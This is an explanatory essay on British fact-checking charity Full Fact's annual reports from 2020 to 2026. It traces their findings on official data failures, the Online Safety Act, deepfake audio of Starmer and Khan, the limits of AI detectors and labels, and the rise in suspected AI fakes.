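# Full Fact's annual reports on misinformation, trust and generative AI

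## Who Full Fact is and what its reports of 2020 to 2023 said

Full Fact is a British charity that checks claims by politicians, public bodies, newspapers and social media users, and presses those responsible to correct their errors. Since 2020 it has also published a yearly report on false and misleading information in the United Kingdom, with recommendations for government, Parliament and internet companies. The first four reports dealt mostly with official statistics, the Covid-19 pandemic and online law. Generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or video from patterns in their training data, became a main subject only in the 2024 report. Several of the remedies Full Fact proposed in 2024 came from the earlier reports.

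Misinformation here means false or misleading information that could cause harm but that nobody created for that purpose. Disinformation is false information that someone creates deliberately to harm a person, group, organisation or country. In *The Full Fact Report 2020*, Hill (2020) distinguished the two slightly differently, by the intent to deceive, and acknowledged that some of what she called misinformation may have been deliberate. Full Fact's checkers mostly do not claim to know people's intent and give them the benefit of the doubt, partly because they think this makes a correction more likely. The charity's preferred term, "bad information", covers both misinformation and disinformation.

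### Money, tools and methods

The charity was founded in 2010, according to Press Gazette's *Full Fact to review news content on Facebook* (2019), and has a cross-party board of trustees. In its review of 2025, Full Fact counted more than 640 fact checks and 74 claims that politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others had corrected or clarified.

Full Fact's income comes from charitable trusts, individual donors and corporate sponsors. In a piece for the Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns on British voting rules, the charity acknowledged that Google and Facebook had both given it money (Google later stopped). In January 2019 it also joined the third-party fact-checking programme run by Facebook, now Meta, which pays independent organisations to check posts and labels the ones they rate as false. So Full Fact has earned money from companies whose conduct it judges. Hill called the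 Facebook programme the "high watermark" of company support for fact checking and urged other platforms to set up their own, which would presumably mean more work for fact checkers. Despite Facebook's funding, she also complained that the company shared too little data and had abolished a rating, "Opinion", that spared posts from demotion.

Full Fact also builds AI tools. They pick out claims worth checking in long documents such as party manifestos and in live debates on television or in Parliament, and they flag when somebody repeats a claim that has already been checked. Human checkers then review the claims. Full Fact reported that 29 organisations in 14 countries used the tools in 2025. It is building another tool with the Spanish fact checker Maldita to look for early signs of a false narrative, so that checkers across Europe can warn people before it spreads.

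Full Fact's staff write the annual reports, and outside readers comment on drafts. The chief executive is responsible for the contents, which the trustees do not necessarily agree with. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, pays for the reports. Its first grant covered three reports, its second ran from 2022 to 2025, and it lists three annual reports among the products of the current grant. The evidence comes from the charity's own fact checks, its record of correction requests, polls it commissions and its staff's reading of bills and regulations. Checkers choose claims that look harmful or are spreading widely, so all the counts reflect Full Fact's workload rather than how common false claims are in British public life.

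### 2020 and 2021: failures of official information

Hill, then the charity's policy manager, based the first report on ten years of work and more than 5,000 fact checks. Her main finding was that responsibility extended well beyond social media companies, the subject of most public argument at the time, to government departments, newspapers, universities, charities and think tanks. She borrowed an image from transport safety, where each layer of defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes line up. Good information, by contrast, has to pass through the holes. Somebody has to collect the right figure, publish it, interpret it properly and report it fairly, and a failure at any one of these steps is enough to spoil it.

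Hill's best evidence is the correction record. In 2019 Full Fact made 126 interventions, from simple correction requests to long efforts to get missing data published, and judged the response fully satisfactory in 51. Hill also cited a poll that Full Fact and the research firm BritainThinks ran a week before the 2019 general election. In it, 54% said that doubts about whom to trust led them to tune out parties and politicians, and 19% agreed that false and misleading claims had put them off voting altogether. The 19% figure doesn't show how many people such claims kept from voting, because the poll statement itself supplied that reason and people who agreed with it may still have voted.

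Hill concluded that anyone who makes serious claims in public should make sure they are accurate, show the evidence for them and put any errors right. The report then made twenty recommendations, including a way for MPs who are not ministers to correct the official record of Parliament. In one on AI, Hill wrote that internet companies must pay for and carry out evaluations of any AI that could affect the information people receive, whether it generates content or enforces rules automatically.

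*The Full Fact report 2021* (Hill, 2021) focused more narrowly on the British government's handling of information during the pandemic. Hill concluded that years of neglect of public data and communications systems had left the country without good information when it most needed it. Her clearest example was social care, where the government already knew that it had little data. As the virus spread through care homes, information that should have helped to slow it was missing. Members of the public sent Full Fact more than 3,000 questions, over a third of them about how to interpret official guidance, and in some cases even the government could not clear up the confusion.

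Hill accepted that nobody can know how differently the response would have gone with better systems. She made ten recommendations, none of which dealt with AI. Her main demand was long-term funding for government data and ageing IT. She also wanted the UK Statistics Authority to produce a rolling five-year forecast of the questions the country would face and the data it would need to answer them.

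### A severity scale for information incidents

The pandemic also led to Full Fact's *Framework for Information Incidents* (2021), an attempt to agree in advance how to judge the severity of an incident and how much response it justifies. Full Fact uses "information incident" to mean an event, such as an attack, riot or disputed election, in which false information spreads fast enough to need a coordinated response. In 2020 companies, governments and fact checkers had largely improvised. Officials from the British and Canadian governments, staff of Facebook, Google and Twitter, and fact checkers from several continents contributed to the framework, according to Full Fact's *How the Framework was created*. Facebook also helped to fund it, according to Full Fact's *A framework for information incidents* (2020).

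Users place an incident on one of five levels:

| Level | Situation and response | Full Fact's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary low levels of misinformation; no extra response | None |
| 2 | An incident may be emerging; monitor and prepare | Health scares about 5G phone masts, UK, April 2019 |
| 3 | An incident is under way; responses begin | Notre-Dame fire, France, April 2019 |
| 4 | A severe incident; coordination steps up | Rumours about Afghan refugees, Turkey, August 2021 |
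| 5 | Rare severity; maximum cooperation, probably for a long time | Start of the Covid-19 pandemic, February 2020 |

They choose a level by working through eleven criteria, including engagement, spread across platforms and languages, repetition by mainstream media, signs of coordination and effects on behaviour. Full Fact deliberately left out numbers, since a large count of shares in Croatia would be a small one in Germany. This makes the top of the scale vague. "Many" popular hashtags accompany the false claims at Level 4 and "numerous" ones do at Level 5, while the description of harm is identical from Level 3 upwards. The criteria also leave much to judgement. Full Fact would have put the 5G incident at Level 3 when vandals attacked phone masts in early 2020, although several recorded cases of changed behaviour are a mark of Level 4.

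The framework is voluntary. Ideally, a group from government, media, technology companies, universities and civil society would agree the level. People Full Fact consulted were clear that governments should not declare a level for everyone else, and they did not think technology companies had the credibility to lead.

### 2022: online law and free speech

In *Full Fact Report 2022*, Glen Tarman, the charity's head of policy, called the Online Safety Bill a missed opportunity with no credible plan for misinformation (Tarman, 2022). Ministers had introduced the Bill to Parliament that March. An earlier government White Paper had promised to tackle harms to individuals "or wider society", but the 2021 draft Bill no longer covered harms to society. For misinformation that could harm an individual adult, the government pointed to regulations it might write later.

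Tarman presented evidence that government officials were already asking platforms to take down lawful posts, which he called "censorship-by-proxy". The government had announced in a press release that officials were identifying and resolving up to 70 incidents a week, without explaining what "resolved" meant, and a minister had declined to tell Parliament how many anti-vaccine posts one unit had reported. One of the ten changes Tarman wanted would have forced the government to publish every attempt to influence a company's decisions about content, accounts or terms of service.

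Full Fact explains its position on free speech most fully here. "Freedom of expression includes the freedom to be wrong", Tarman wrote, and platforms should restrict content only as a last resort. They can first attach a fact check, show users reliable information, or add friction, meaning a small obstacle that makes people pause before they share. He cited Twitter's experiment with a prompt to read an article before sharing it, in which people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often. He also cited a study in several countries, including the UK, in which fact checks reduced belief in false claims and people retained the correct information for weeks. His cautionary example was Facebook's removal of posts suggesting that Covid-19 was man-made, a policy the company later reversed.

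The study is stronger support than Twitter's data, because Twitter measured clicks, and a person can open an article and still believe something false. Labelling is also harder to separate from restricting than the principle suggests. Under Facebook's programme, a "false" rating from Full Fact adds a warning to a post and also makes it appear lower in users' feeds. Hill recognised this problem in 2020 and asked for a "more context needed" rating that would flag a post without demoting it.

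The 2022 report discussed AI as the software that decides what users see and what platforms remove. Tarman argued that the effects of a moderation algorithm are hard to see, whereas anyone can eventually tell whether an aeroplane is safe, and that nobody outside the company examines the algorithm's design. He wanted Ofcom, the communications regulator that would enforce the new law, to have clear powers to test such algorithms continuously, and he wanted accredited researchers to have access to platform data.

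He also wanted Ofcom to be able to convene a response to information incidents without a minister's instruction. A government forum on disinformation had already included Full Fact's severity levels in its crisis procedures, but the Bill did little to address such incidents.

Tarman proposed that Britain copy Canada's way of handling threats to elections. If the security services discovered a threat during a British campaign, the government, itself fighting the election, would decide whether to warn voters. Canada's Critical Election Incident Public Protocol gives that decision to a panel of five senior civil servants. If the panel judges that an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, it informs the prime minister, party officials and the elections body. The public then receives a notice with the known facts and any steps people should take to protect themselves,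 unless national security prevents it.

The panel issued no notice in the 2019 election, which Tarman regarded as the desired outcome, and an independent evaluation found value in having a non-political mechanism. But with no notice issued, the election provided little evidence of how voters would react to one. A warning could itself reduce trust in the vote, and the protocol accepts that risk as a reason not to issue one. British ministers have since declined to adopt such a protocol.

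### 2023: uncorrected claims and the shrinking Online Safety Bill

With a general election less than two years away, Full Fact (2023) returned to politicians' conduct. As many as 50 MPs, including two prime ministers, had failed to correct false, unevidenced or misleading claims in 2022 despite repeated requests. In one case, Priti Patel, then home secretary, told Parliament that about 60% of people arriving in small boats over the summer were Albanian. The Home Office would not publish the data, but Full Fact eventually obtained figures through a freedom of information request, and they showed that she was wrong.

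The main demand of the twelve was for new parliamentary rules that would make it easy for any MP to correct a mistake and would punish those who refused. In both 2020 and 2021, Hill had asked for a way for ordinary MPs to correct mistakes. By 2023, about 40,000 people had joined the charity's campaign for this.

In July 2022 ministers committed to including harmful health misinformation in the content that the Online Safety Bill would require the largest platforms to address for adult users. Later that year, facing criticism that these provisions for adults threatened free speech, the government sent the Bill back to a Commons committee and removed them. Platforms would no longer have to assess risks to adults or explain how they treated legal but harmful content. Instead they would have to apply their own terms of service consistently and give adults filters for certain kinds of content,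 not including misinformation.

Full Fact thought the free speech objection misread the clauses. The clauses had required a platform to assess a risk, publish a policy and follow it, but that policy could be to leave the content up. Full Fact conceded that the definitions were loose and depended on regulations nobody had seen. It still argued for keeping some duty because of what companies do without one. Twitter, for example, had recently stopped enforcing its policy on Covid-19 misinformation, and no regulator could object. A House of Lords committee recommended restoring the adult risk assessments, but the government refused.

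The Bill's narrower scope also shaped Full Fact's first sustained comments on generative AI. A minister had told Parliament that the Bill would cover AI features in search engines and AI bots that interact with user content. Full Fact replied that this would do little against AI-made misinformation, because the Bill no longer covered most misinformation. Its chief executive, Will Moy, had warned MPs that automatically generated text, images and datasets could kick up "so much dust that no one can see what is going on". Full Fact asked ministers to address generative AI explicitly in their plans for AI regulation and wanted independent researchers to have access to the models. The chapter's warnings were predictions that relied on Moy's testimony and the general alarm after ChatGPT's release, and it included no AI fake that the charity's own checkers had caught.

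The Bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023. Its duties on platforms and search engines mainly concern illegal content and harm to children. It also created an offence of sending a message known to be false with intent to cause harm. Full Fact had thought this offence unsuitable for moderation at internet scale because an algorithm cannot reliably judge what a sender knew or intended. Two provisions explicitly cover misinformation. One requires Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation, and the other gives it new media literacy duties, which ministers had dropped from the Bill in 2022 but which returned before it became law. Neither provision requires platforms to act on false but lawful posts that adults see, and Full Fact's 2024 report called for Parliament to amend the Act.

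## The 2024 report on trust and truth in the age of AI

In April 2024 Full Fact (2024) published its fifth annual report, *Trust and truth in the age of AI*. Britain had to hold a general election by the following January. In Full Fact's *Tackling bad information can help the next government rebuild trust in politics* (2024), Chris Morris, the charity's new chief executive, said the election was expected to be the "dirtiest contest ever". About two thirds of the annual report covers AI and online information, and the rest covers honesty in politics.

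### How cheap fakes could damage trust

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Making one used to take a lot of computing power and skill, but by 2024 a smartphone app was enough. Full Fact therefore expected people already running disinformation campaigns to produce more and better fakes, and other people to share them in good faith because they looked real. More recent evidence supports the point that fakes can look real. When the British consumer organisation Which? (2026) showed people a mixture of real and fake videos, 70% got at least one wrong.

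Generative AI also produces unintended falsehoods. A chatbot gives the most likely answer to a prompt, which may be wrong, and users who repeat the mistake are often unaware of it. Chatbots can also invent references, which can make even an outlandish claim look credible. In one test that Full Fact cited, ChatGPT gave the right verdict on a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens but supported it with an invented study from the US Department of Agriculture.

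Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called the advantage this gives the guilty the "liar's dividend". Full Fact expected the dividend to grow as people became familiar with the tools. It cited an Indian politician who had dismissed scandalous audio clips as deepfakes, but had not yet seen a British example.

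These steps led to the report's broadest claim, that a flood of fake or poor content might do more to lower trust in information generally than to spread belief in any one falsehood. If so, debunking a fake repairs only part of the damage, because people who read the correction also learn how convincing a fake can be.

An American study from two months earlier supports the liar's dividend but not the general loss of trust. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 adults, who learned of real scandals involving four politicians and then read statements in which the politician called the story fake. These false denials won the politician more support than silence or an apology did. They worked against written reports, which politicians could call fake long before generative AI, but largely failed against video. They generally did not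 reduce trust in the media. Full Fact's worry could still be right, because a survey experiment can't show what years of exposure to fakes would do. Schiff and colleagues also tested only text and video, whereas the fakes that most alarmed British politicians in 2023 were audio.

### The Starmer and Khan clips

Full Fact reported a "small, but noticeable, rise" in suspected AI fakes among the claims it checked, but gave no count. Its main examples were two recordings of Labour politicians from autumn 2023.

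On the opening day of Labour's conference in October 2023, an anonymous account on X posted a clip in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, appeared to swear at his staff. The clip had more than 1.5 million views by the time Full Fact published its check of the Starmer clip (2023). The checkers could show that the account was unreliable, because it had earlier claimed that Starmer backed the death penalty in an interview, when he has repeatedly opposed it. But the clip contained no names or recognisable background noise to help verify it, and they could not tell whether it was AI-generated, edited in some other way or an impression.

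Specialists were not much more certain. Mike Russell, an audio producer, found no AI glitches in the clip, and some of his tests suggested that it was real. But he also made extremely realistic fakes of Starmer's voice with cloning tools. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, put the chance of manipulation at 75%, according to The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*. The Record also said it understood that British government analysis had confirmed the clip was fake, but it gave no details of the method. Two Conservative MPs publicly called it a deepfake. Full Fact asked one of them, the security minister Tom Tugendhat, what he based this on, but he did not reply.

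A month later, just before Armistice Day, a clip spread in which a voice like London mayor Sadiq Khan's suggested postponing Remembrance weekend in favour of a pro-Palestinian march. Full Fact (2023) checked the clip and again could not establish how it was made.

The Khan clip is the report's best evidence of actual harm, although most of that evidence comes from the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*. Hateful comments about the mayor increased sharply, and a man who ran an account with more than 58,000 followers apologised for sharing the fake. Counter-protesters clashed with police on the day of the march. But the prime minister had already called the march disrespectful and the home secretary had wanted it cancelled, so nobody can say how much difference the clip made. The BBC traced the clip to a TikTok account whose owner denied making it, and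 the police concluded that it was not a criminal offence.

Clips like these also keep circulating after being debunked. Full Fact was still checking the Khan audio in April 2024, when it thought the clip was likely a deepfake. Another recording from October 2023, in which Starmer supposedly says he hates Liverpool, circulated again before Labour's 2025 conference in the city. One post on X drew more than 270,000 views, according to Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025).

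### Elections abroad and expectations at home

Neither clip came from a known political campaign. For campaigns that used AI, Full Fact looked abroad:

- In the United States, the Republican National Committee disclosed that it had used AI images in an advert about a second Biden term.
- Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used what most experts judged to be AI images of Donald Trump hugging the health adviser Anthony Fauci, with no disclosure.
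- Argentina's presidential candidates used AI images of themselves and each other, mostly labelled or obviously fake.
- In Venezuela, an influence operation invented a news source and gave it AI-generated human faces.
- A consultant to a rival Democrat paid a magician to fake Joe Biden's voice for automated calls that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

These cases show that campaigners were using the tools, in some cases openly, but not whether this affected votes. In Slovakia, a fake conversation between a party leader and a journalist appeared two days before the 2023 election, and Full Fact acknowledged that even experts there did not know whether it had made a difference.

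Full Fact thought it unlikely that any single deepfake would sway significant numbers of votes in a British election. It worried more about a mass of hoaxes just before polling day, because fact checkers would struggle to debunk them and broadcasters cannot cover campaign issues while the polls are open. It also cited a warning from John Pullinger, chair of the Electoral Commission, that attention to deepfakes could draw coverage away from the real campaign.

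The report's figures on public opinion come from Ipsos' *Full Fact UK Public Attitudes Research* (2024), an online poll of 2,000 adults in December 2023. Asked about the next general election, 75% expected misinformation to have at least some impact on the result, 58% expected the same of deepfakes and 54% of generative AI. Full Fact described the 58% as people "concerned about the impact of deepfakes", but the question was about expected impact, and people can expect an effect without being worried by it. Deepfakes are made with generative AI, so anyone who expects an impact from deepfakes should expect one from generative AI too. The figure for generative AI was nonetheless lower, presumably because some respondents were reacting to the more familiar or more alarming word.

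Ipsos asked people to predict an effect on an election that had not yet happened, so the poll is not evidence of harm. Respondents also seem to have worried more about other voters than about themselves. While 71% were concerned that false claims would mislead voters in the campaign, only 25% worried that their own political opinions were based on false information.

People who believe that AI has distorted an election may reject the result even if AI had no effect. Full Fact gave this as a reason for politicians to reassure voters in advance. But warnings about AI, including Full Fact's own, could add to the same doubts.

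### Why neither detectors nor labels were enough

Full Fact did not quote the results of automatic detectors in its fact checks because it found that they did not work consistently. The conflicting tests on the Starmer clip are one example. Full Fact's *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* (2023) gives another, in which a free detector wrongly classed an apparently real photograph from the Israel-Gaza conflict as AI-made. The photograph seemed to show the burnt body of a baby. Misclassifying such a photograph creates a liar's dividend of its own, because it gives people who want to deny an atrocity something that looks like forensic proof.

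Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if most of the material it scanned were genuine. Intel claimed 96% accuracy for its tool. If that held for real and fake videos alike, and 100 in every 10,000 videos were fake, the tool would catch 96 of the fakes but also flag 396 genuine videos. About four in five of its warnings would therefore be wrong. Full Fact wanted companies to publish the accuracy of the detectors they use in moderation. Meta had not done so, and OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector for AI-written text because it performed poorly.

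Forgers can also use a public detector to test a fake and adjust it until it passes, so Full Fact wanted the best tools restricted to verified fact checkers and similar groups. It also praised a service run by WITNESS, a human rights organisation, that connects fact checkers with forensic experts. The experts don't always reach a firm answer. In Full Fact's *Keir Starmer video calling some Savile claims 'slightly frivolous' is deepfake*, they concluded that AI had altered the video but could not be certain about the sound.

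One way to identify AI content is to mark it when it is made. Full Fact used a distinction between indirect and direct disclosure from Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and campaigners. Indirect disclosure is a technical signal in the file, such as metadata that records how the item was made and edited, as under the C2PA standard, or an invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID. Direct disclosure is what users see, such as a label beside a post. A platform can turn the signal into a label only if its systems can read it, so Full Fact asked companies to agree on a small number of common standards.

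Labels were also only a partial solution. They depend on wide participation, and a forger can choose a tool that adds no signal. Full Fact feared that users would tire of labels if they appeared everywhere, and that labelling some posts might lower trust in accurate posts that had no label. An AI label also doesn't show whether a post is true, since AI can illustrate an accurate article and a real photograph with a false caption would carry no AI label.

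A year later, Full Fact still found AI detectors unreliable, but watermarks had begun to help. *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* (2025) described how a SynthID watermark revealed the use of AI in a viral image of masked men carrying axes in a hospital. Google told Full Fact that the watermark cannot show whether AI made a whole picture or only altered an existing one. Visible watermarks also helped, though anyone can crop them out.

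### Platform policies on AI content

In early 2024 each platform had its own rules on what users had to disclose. Full Fact compared the published policies of several services, without assessing how well the companies enforced them:

| Service | Main rule | Labels | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and Threads (Meta) | No AI video likely to convince an average person that someone said words they did not | Planned for AI content that Meta detects or users disclose | Removal or less distribution; unnamed penalties for failing to disclose |
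| YouTube | Users must disclose realistic synthetic content; no doctored content that risks serious harm | Promised, and more prominent on some sensitive topics | Removal, loss of monetisation, possible suspension |
| TikTok | Users must disclose realistic AI scenes; no AI likenesses of private people, or of public figures in endorsements | Users can add them | None stated |
| X | No synthetic media that may deceive people and lead to harm | Possible | Deletion, less visibility, possible suspension |
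| LinkedIn | No synthetic media that distorts real events and is likely to cause harm | Not mentioned | Removal or less distribution |

Policies differed even within one company. Meta had detailed rules for Facebook, but on WhatsApp it only warned that some AI images might not be accurate or appropriate. The wording of rules could also leave large gaps. The Record, citing Wired, reported that Meta's ban did not cover the Slovak fake because the ban applied only to video.

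Full Fact wanted the law to require every policy to define AI-generated content, state whether the company bans it or only requires disclosure, explain how the company uses the information that people disclose, and set out the penalties for breaking the rules. It also asked companies to explain how they check their own compliance and to employ enough human moderators. These minimum requirements would not oblige a company to ban anything, in keeping with the charity's preference for labels over removal. But a company could technically meet them with a clear and very permissive policy.

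### Fifteen recommendations

The Online Safety Act did little about AI misinformation, and in January 2024 Ofcom told Full Fact that even the Act's provisions relating to elections would not be in place until after the general election. The report therefore combined long-term demands for legislation with voluntary steps that companies and parties could take at once. By addressee, the fifteen recommendations are:

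- Government and Parliament (nine): amend or replace the Online Safety Act to cover harmful misinformation, especially about health or made with AI; build on existing principles for AI regulation to tackle AI misinformation; give Ofcom oversight of platforms' AI policies; secure access to platform data for researchers and fact checkers; spend more on media literacy; explain how government will work with platforms during the election; finish reforming parliamentary corrections and hold dishonest MPs to account; require ministers to provide evidence for their claims; and legislate on deceptive campaigning, political advertising and the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers.
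- Ofcom (one): work with platforms so that media literacy schemes meet people's needs and reach as many of them as possible.
- Platforms and technology companies (three): improve their policies on AI misinformation without waiting for legislation; join international standards for indirect disclosure and be open about the accuracy of detectors; and give fact checkers long-term funding.
- Political parties (two): commit publicly to responsible use of AI, and campaign honestly.

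Much of this list would have made sense without generative AI. Full Fact repeated its 2023 recommendation on ministers' evidence word for word. Its examples of health misinformation were also familiar, such as posts that linked a children's flu vaccine to Strep A infections or recommended lemons for cancer. These examples support stronger rules on health misinformation but don't show that AI had made the problem worse.

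Several demands would also benefit fact checkers, including Full Fact. It wanted platforms to fund fact-checking organisations and their tools, and companies to give fact checkers detection software and data. The case for data is stronger. Meta would not tell fact checkers how many posts in each country carried their labels, or whether users there shared labelled posts less. Such figures could embarrass fact checkers as easily as help them, and Full Fact accepted that some might redirect their work as a result. Without these figures, it is harder to assess the demand for long-term funding.

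Full Fact asked parties to make a four-part commitment on AI, which it had been developing with the think tank Demos. Parties would promise not to create materially misleading content with generative AI, to label other content they altered with it, to avoid spreading misleading fakes from any source, and to publish guidelines for everyone working for them. Satire and trivial edits would get some leeway. None of the main parties had made such a commitment when the report came out.

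A promise from parties could not have stopped the anonymous accounts that posted the Starmer and Khan clips. The promise not to spread fakes is more relevant, because a false recording does less damage if the victim's opponents refuse to use it. In October 2023, for example, Tugendhat asked people not to forward the Starmer clip.

The second half of the report covers politicians' own honesty, which affects whether people believe them when they deny a deepfake. Full Fact cited a survey in which only 9% of British adults trusted politicians to tell the truth, and argued that politicians had to earn that trust. In the previous year, MPs had left 14 claims uncorrected in the parliamentary record after Full Fact wrote to them, although a simpler corrections system for all MPs was due that April. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had corrected the record once in response to seven requests since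 2022. He had also claimed that waiting times in accident and emergency departments were the best in two years, and Full Fact concluded that supporting data probably did not exist. Full Fact asked parties to sign a separate pledge to campaign honestly, with truthful claims and advertising, manifestos that outsiders could scrutinise and no deceptive tactics. By March 2024 the Greens, Plaid Cymru, the SDLP and the Alliance Party had signed, but the Conservatives and Labour had not.

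## What the 2025 and 2026 reports found about AI-generated misinformation

The July 2024 general election was the first big British test of the warnings about deepfakes. Full Fact (2025) concluded that people had overestimated the threat. The campaign had featured political spin, misinformation on social media and cheapfakes, which are misleading media made by simple means such as crude editing or a false caption. A year later, Full Fact (2026) reported a steep rise in the number of suspected AI fakes it was checking. It had also begun to worry about chatbots and AI search summaries giving people wrong answers.

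### The 2024 election and the summer riots

During the campaign, Full Fact spent more than 450 hours monitoring the debate and reached about 217 verdicts on claims or repeated claims. Its leading examples of misleading claims came from the main parties. Rishi Sunak said Labour's plans would mean "£2,000 higher taxes for every working family" and appeared to attribute the figure to independent Treasury officials. It was a Conservative estimate that assumed Labour would fill any gap in its budget with taxes rather than borrowing. Labour said Conservative plans would add £4,800 to people's mortgages, a figure that depended on an equally speculative £71 billion of extra borrowing. The Conservatives also ran possibly more than 800 versions of an online advert about a national low-emission zone that Labour denied planning.

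The cheapfakes were cruder. In one clip Rachel Reeves, then shadow chancellor, seemed lost for words when an interviewer asked about the public finances, but the full footage showed a delay on the line. Another cheapfake combined two photographs so that Sunak appeared to stand in front of a Morrisons supermarket sign reading "moron". Full Fact called cheapfakes "obviously false" but thought they had been effective in misleading voters. Its evidence is that captions on the Sunak picture suggested many people believed it, which doesn't show that the picture changed anybody's vote.

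Few suspected deepfakes attracted much attention. In one recording, Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary, seemed to swear and say he didn't care about Palestinians being killed. A 2023 recording in which Keir Starmer supposedly says he hates Liverpool also resurfaced, and one post had more than 400,000 views. Fact checkers could not establish whether either clip was AI-generated.

The best evidence that deepfakes mattered little comes from outside Full Fact. In a guest essay for the charity, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, wrote that his team had found just 16 viral cases in the UK. In a survey by the institute, only 5.7% of more than 1,400 people could recall seeing a viral political deepfake. But about a quarter of voters told the Electoral Commission that they had seen or heard a deepfake about the election. The questions differed,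 and self-reports are a poor measure anyway, because people don't notice a good deepfake and can mistake something genuine for a fake. Some social media users thought that Mark Matlock, a real Reform UK candidate, might not exist because he "looked AI-generated" on his leaflets.

The result fits the 2024 report's view that no single deepfake was likely to sway a British election. Full Fact had been more worried about a mass of last-minute hoaxes, but those did not appear either. It suggested that this was because the election came slightly earlier than many people expected, leaving less time to prepare fakes, and because a Labour victory looked so certain that there was little point in interfering. Nobody has tested either explanation. If they are right, though, 2024 is a poor guide to what would happen in a close race.

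The riots that summer did far more damage. After a knife attack killed three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, social media users spread a false name for the attacker, "Ali Al-Shakati", and a rumour that he had arrived in Britain on a small boat. Rioters then attacked mosques, police officers and asylum seekers, and police arrested more than 1,200 people.

Most of the misleading pictures from the riots that Full Fact described were real pictures with false captions. One said to show men with "knives and swords" in Stoke came from a Yemeni wedding in Birmingham, and a post demanding "no more mosques" showed the Brighton Royal Pavilion. The chapter on the riots describes only one AI image, of police officers kneeling before men in Islamic dress. The false name was text that anyone could have typed, and TikTok's search bar then suggested it to users who had not looked for it.

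Full Fact also blamed the slow official response. Contempt of court rules, which protect trials from prejudice, limited what police and ministers felt able to say, and rumours spread in the absence of official information. Full Fact accepted that the riots had other causes, so its account can't show how much of the violence would have happened without the false claims. But the account is a strong argument against a misinformation policy that covers only AI.

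### The ratings and recommendations of 2025

The 2025 report introduced ratings for each of its four parts, in words instead of numbers:

| Part | Main rating | Other ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Online misinformation | Volume "out of control" | Government should act swiftly and robustly; platforms' response disappointing and insufficient |
| Legislation | More ambitious laws urgently needed | Government should reconsider its handling of online safety and focus more on safety in AI law |
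| Platforms | "Significant backward steps" in policies | Government should scrutinise platforms far more |
| Interventions, such as corrections and media literacy | Positive signs but more action required | Build on progress in media literacy; politicians should take more responsibility for corrections; fact-checking technology needs wider use |

Full Fact planned to return to these ratings in later reports, but the 2026 report contains none. Full Fact set no scale and no criteria for moving from one rating to another, and several of the ratings are recommendations rather than assessments. "Out of control" is also a strong verdict on a volume that it did not measure.

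In its chapter on AI regulation, Full Fact argued that ministers were concentrating on economic growth, national security and the most advanced models, while people were already using tools that could produce false content. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but a bill expected in late 2024 had not appeared. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security. Full Fact objected that the new focus neglected bias and the data used to train models. The government replied that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities for the institute.

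The chapter's most practical example was labelling AI-generated content. Grok, xAI's chatbot, put a visible mark in the corner of its images. Google's Gemini models embedded the SynthID watermark, and OpenAI had experimented with visible marks on images from its free service but not its paid one. Full Fact wanted Britain to adopt a rule like the one in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic content so that others can detect it. It did not want Britain to copy the whole Act.

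The seven recommendations reflected Donald Trump's return to the White House and Meta's decision to end third-party fact checking in the United States:

- Government should resist pressure from the Trump administration when it writes laws on online safety and AI; make platforms that work less with fact checkers explain how they will counter misinformation instead; and make misinformation a legislative priority even where it is legal.
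- Meta should keep its fact-checking programme elsewhere and restore it in the United States. Platforms that rely on Community Notes, in which users write the corrections, should involve independent fact checkers.
- Ofcom's new advisory committee on misinformation should be outspoken and propose legal protections, and the regulator's media literacy work should cover all ages and the risks from generative AI.

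Only two of the seven mention AI. Three defend the role of fact checkers on platforms, at a time when Full Fact itself stood to lose work and income.

### What the count of AI fakes can show

By 2026 Full Fact had better figures on its own encounters with AI. It had compiled a dataset of 238 fact checks, published since 2023, of content that its checkers suspected was AI-generated or manipulated. The report gives the totals for 2023, 2025 and early 2026, which leaves 23 for 2024:

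| Period | Fact checks | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Just under 1 |
| 2024 | 23 | About 2 |
| 2025 | 137 | About 11 |
| January to April 2026 | 68 | 17 |

The number therefore rose sixfold between 2024 and 2025, to roughly a fifth of the fact checks the charity published that year. Full Fact noted that it would write more than 200 in 2026 if the early rate continued. It may well not continue, because the first months of 2026 included a war with Iran that prompted many fakes, among them a supposed picture of a funeral for children killed in a missile strike. The rise has also been uneven. In October 2025 alone, the charity suspected AI in at least 27 of its checks, well above the monthly average for early 2026.

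Like Full Fact's other counts, these reflect what its checkers chose to check, not how common AI fakes are, as the charity acknowledged about its monthly figures. The count could double if editors assigned twice as many checkers to AI fakes, even if the number of fakes online stayed the same. If fakes grew tenfold but the team had no time for more checks, the count wouldn't rise. Checkers may also have become better at recognising AI, partly because more tools now add watermarks, and they may still miss the most convincing fakes.

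The dataset shows that AI fakes now take up a large part of one fact checker's work, which they did not in 2024. Full Fact says other European fact checkers have seen a similar rise. The EU's diplomatic service found AI in 147 of the foreign influence incidents it detected in 2025, compared with 41 in 2024, although these figures, like the dataset, cover only what investigators found. Full Fact still considered the misleading use of genuine information more common than fabrication.

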